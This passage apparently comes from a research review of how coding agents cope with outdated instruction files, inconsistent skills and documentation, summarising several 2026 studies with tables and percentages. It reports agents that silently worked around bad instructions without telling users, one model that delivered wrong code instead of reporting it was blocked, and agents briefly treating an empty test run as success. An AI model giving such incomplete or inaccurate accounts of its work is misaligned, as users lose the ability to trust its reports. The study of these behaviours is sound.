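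Only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path mentioned the problem in the final reply, so in most cases the user would never have found out. Seventeen of those 21 came from the 20 runs in which the bug report named the faulty function and Sonnet typically ran into the bad command while checking its fix. In the other 20 runs, Sonnet ran into the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. No agent corrected the instruction file or suggested doing so, although the tasks didn't ask for that.

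Correcting an outdated line works better than deleting it. Sonnet needed as many calls without the test command as with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mohammadi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since having no standard was better than a bad one but much worse than a correct one.

### Whether running something reveals the error

Agents produced the wrong style in Xu and Wu's experiment but fixed nearly every bug in Mehtiyev and colleagues'. The most likely reason for the difference is that an agent discovers a wrong path when it tries to open the missing folder, and then has to look elsewhere. Code that uses `print` instead of logging runs normally, and Claude Code's runs passed all the tests with or without the extra sentence, so no failure gave the agent a reason to reconsider the rule.

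Running the code also shows which side is wrong, at least when the conflict is about a path. Claude Code noticed nearly every conflict in Xu and Wu's projects, but noticing didn't help it choose a side, and it deferred to the file. The failure also has to be visible. When `tail` hid the pyflow command's error, agents briefly treated an empty test run as a success.

This may also help explain why agents reported conflicts so differently in the two studies. In Xu and Wu's projects, the conflict was still there in the finished code, so Claude Code had something to explain. An agent that has worked around a missing folder leaves a correct fix and nothing obvious to explain. Reporting also depends on the model. When Mohammadi and colleagues deleted values that a task needed, Claude Opus reported in all eight runs that it was blocked, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI reported this in none of its eight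 runs and delivered wrong code instead.

### Skills whose instructions and scripts disagree

A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, such as drawing charts. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. About two-thirds of the skills had at least one.

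They then built 49 tasks around inconsistencies in real skills and repaired each skill with the smallest possible change. Three models each attempted every task three times with the original skill and three times with the repaired one, for 441 pairs of runs. The scores are the average share of checks that the result passed. A model "followed" the error if a check tied to it failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one. It "recovered" if the error came up during the run but the result still passed those checks.

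| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Followed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% | 56% |

Even a flawed skill was much better than none, so these errors do less harm overall than the bad standard in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment. A skill contains plenty of correct information besides the error, whereas the bad standard was wrong on every decision that counted. The models opened the skill in 97% of runs, so the differences between models come from what they did after reading it.

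The type of error also mattered. Of the 97 runs that followed an error, 41 involved over-promises, where the script lacked something in the instructions. When the instructions and the script directly contradicted each other, models recovered in 13 of 18 runs. An over-promise can go unnoticed. In one chart-drawing skill, the instructions require sorting the data so that the same input always gives the same chart, but the example script skips the sorting. The script still draws a chart, so an agent would have to compare charts from differently ordered data to see the problem.

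This fits the idea that agents correct errors that show up when they run something, but Fan and colleagues didn't sort the errors by whether they caused a visible failure. Some over-promises do cause one, such as instructions that mention an option the script doesn't accept. Fan and colleagues also designed the tasks so that avoiding the faulty part would take more work than using it, so agents in ordinary use probably run into such errors less often.

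Repairing a skill didn't always help. In 103 pairs the relevant check failed with both versions, and in 28 of these the repaired skill led to more failures than the original. When the models did recover, they first spent an average of 12 turns on the wrong path.

### How often agents read and check documentation

Even without an error message, an agent can catch an outdated document by comparing it with the code. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, looked for such comparisons in 557 recorded sessions of developers using coding agents for real work. Agents read, searched or wrote documentation in 56.7% of the sessions, but these actions made up only 3.2% of all events.

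Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of the documentation activity, the agents' own plans and notes for another 25.1%, and reference documentation for libraries for only 1.3%. After 2,034 failures, such as failed tests or tool errors, agents first turned to documentation in only 5.4% of cases. They more often read code (31%) or tried again (20%).

Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against a document. Agents ran a test within three actions of reading documentation 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% after other actions. Some of this gap is expected, because agents often read before changing anything worth testing, but the gap remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the task.

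These logs record only actions, so they would not show a comparison the model made in its reasoning. They also leave out docstrings inside source files, and instruction files that the agent loads automatically and doesn't reopen. The absence of visible checks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Claude Code compared `CLAUDE.md` with the code in nearly every run of Xu and Wu's experiment, but the only sign of this was a remark in its final reply.

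Agents do edit documentation, including their own instructions. In a separate set of 33,097 proposed changes by coding agents, Gao and Chen found that 41.5% changed documentation and 692 changed an `AGENTS.md` file. When an agent changed code and documentation in separate commits, it changed the code first in 82.5% of cases. Until the second commit, the documentation may describe code that no longer exists.
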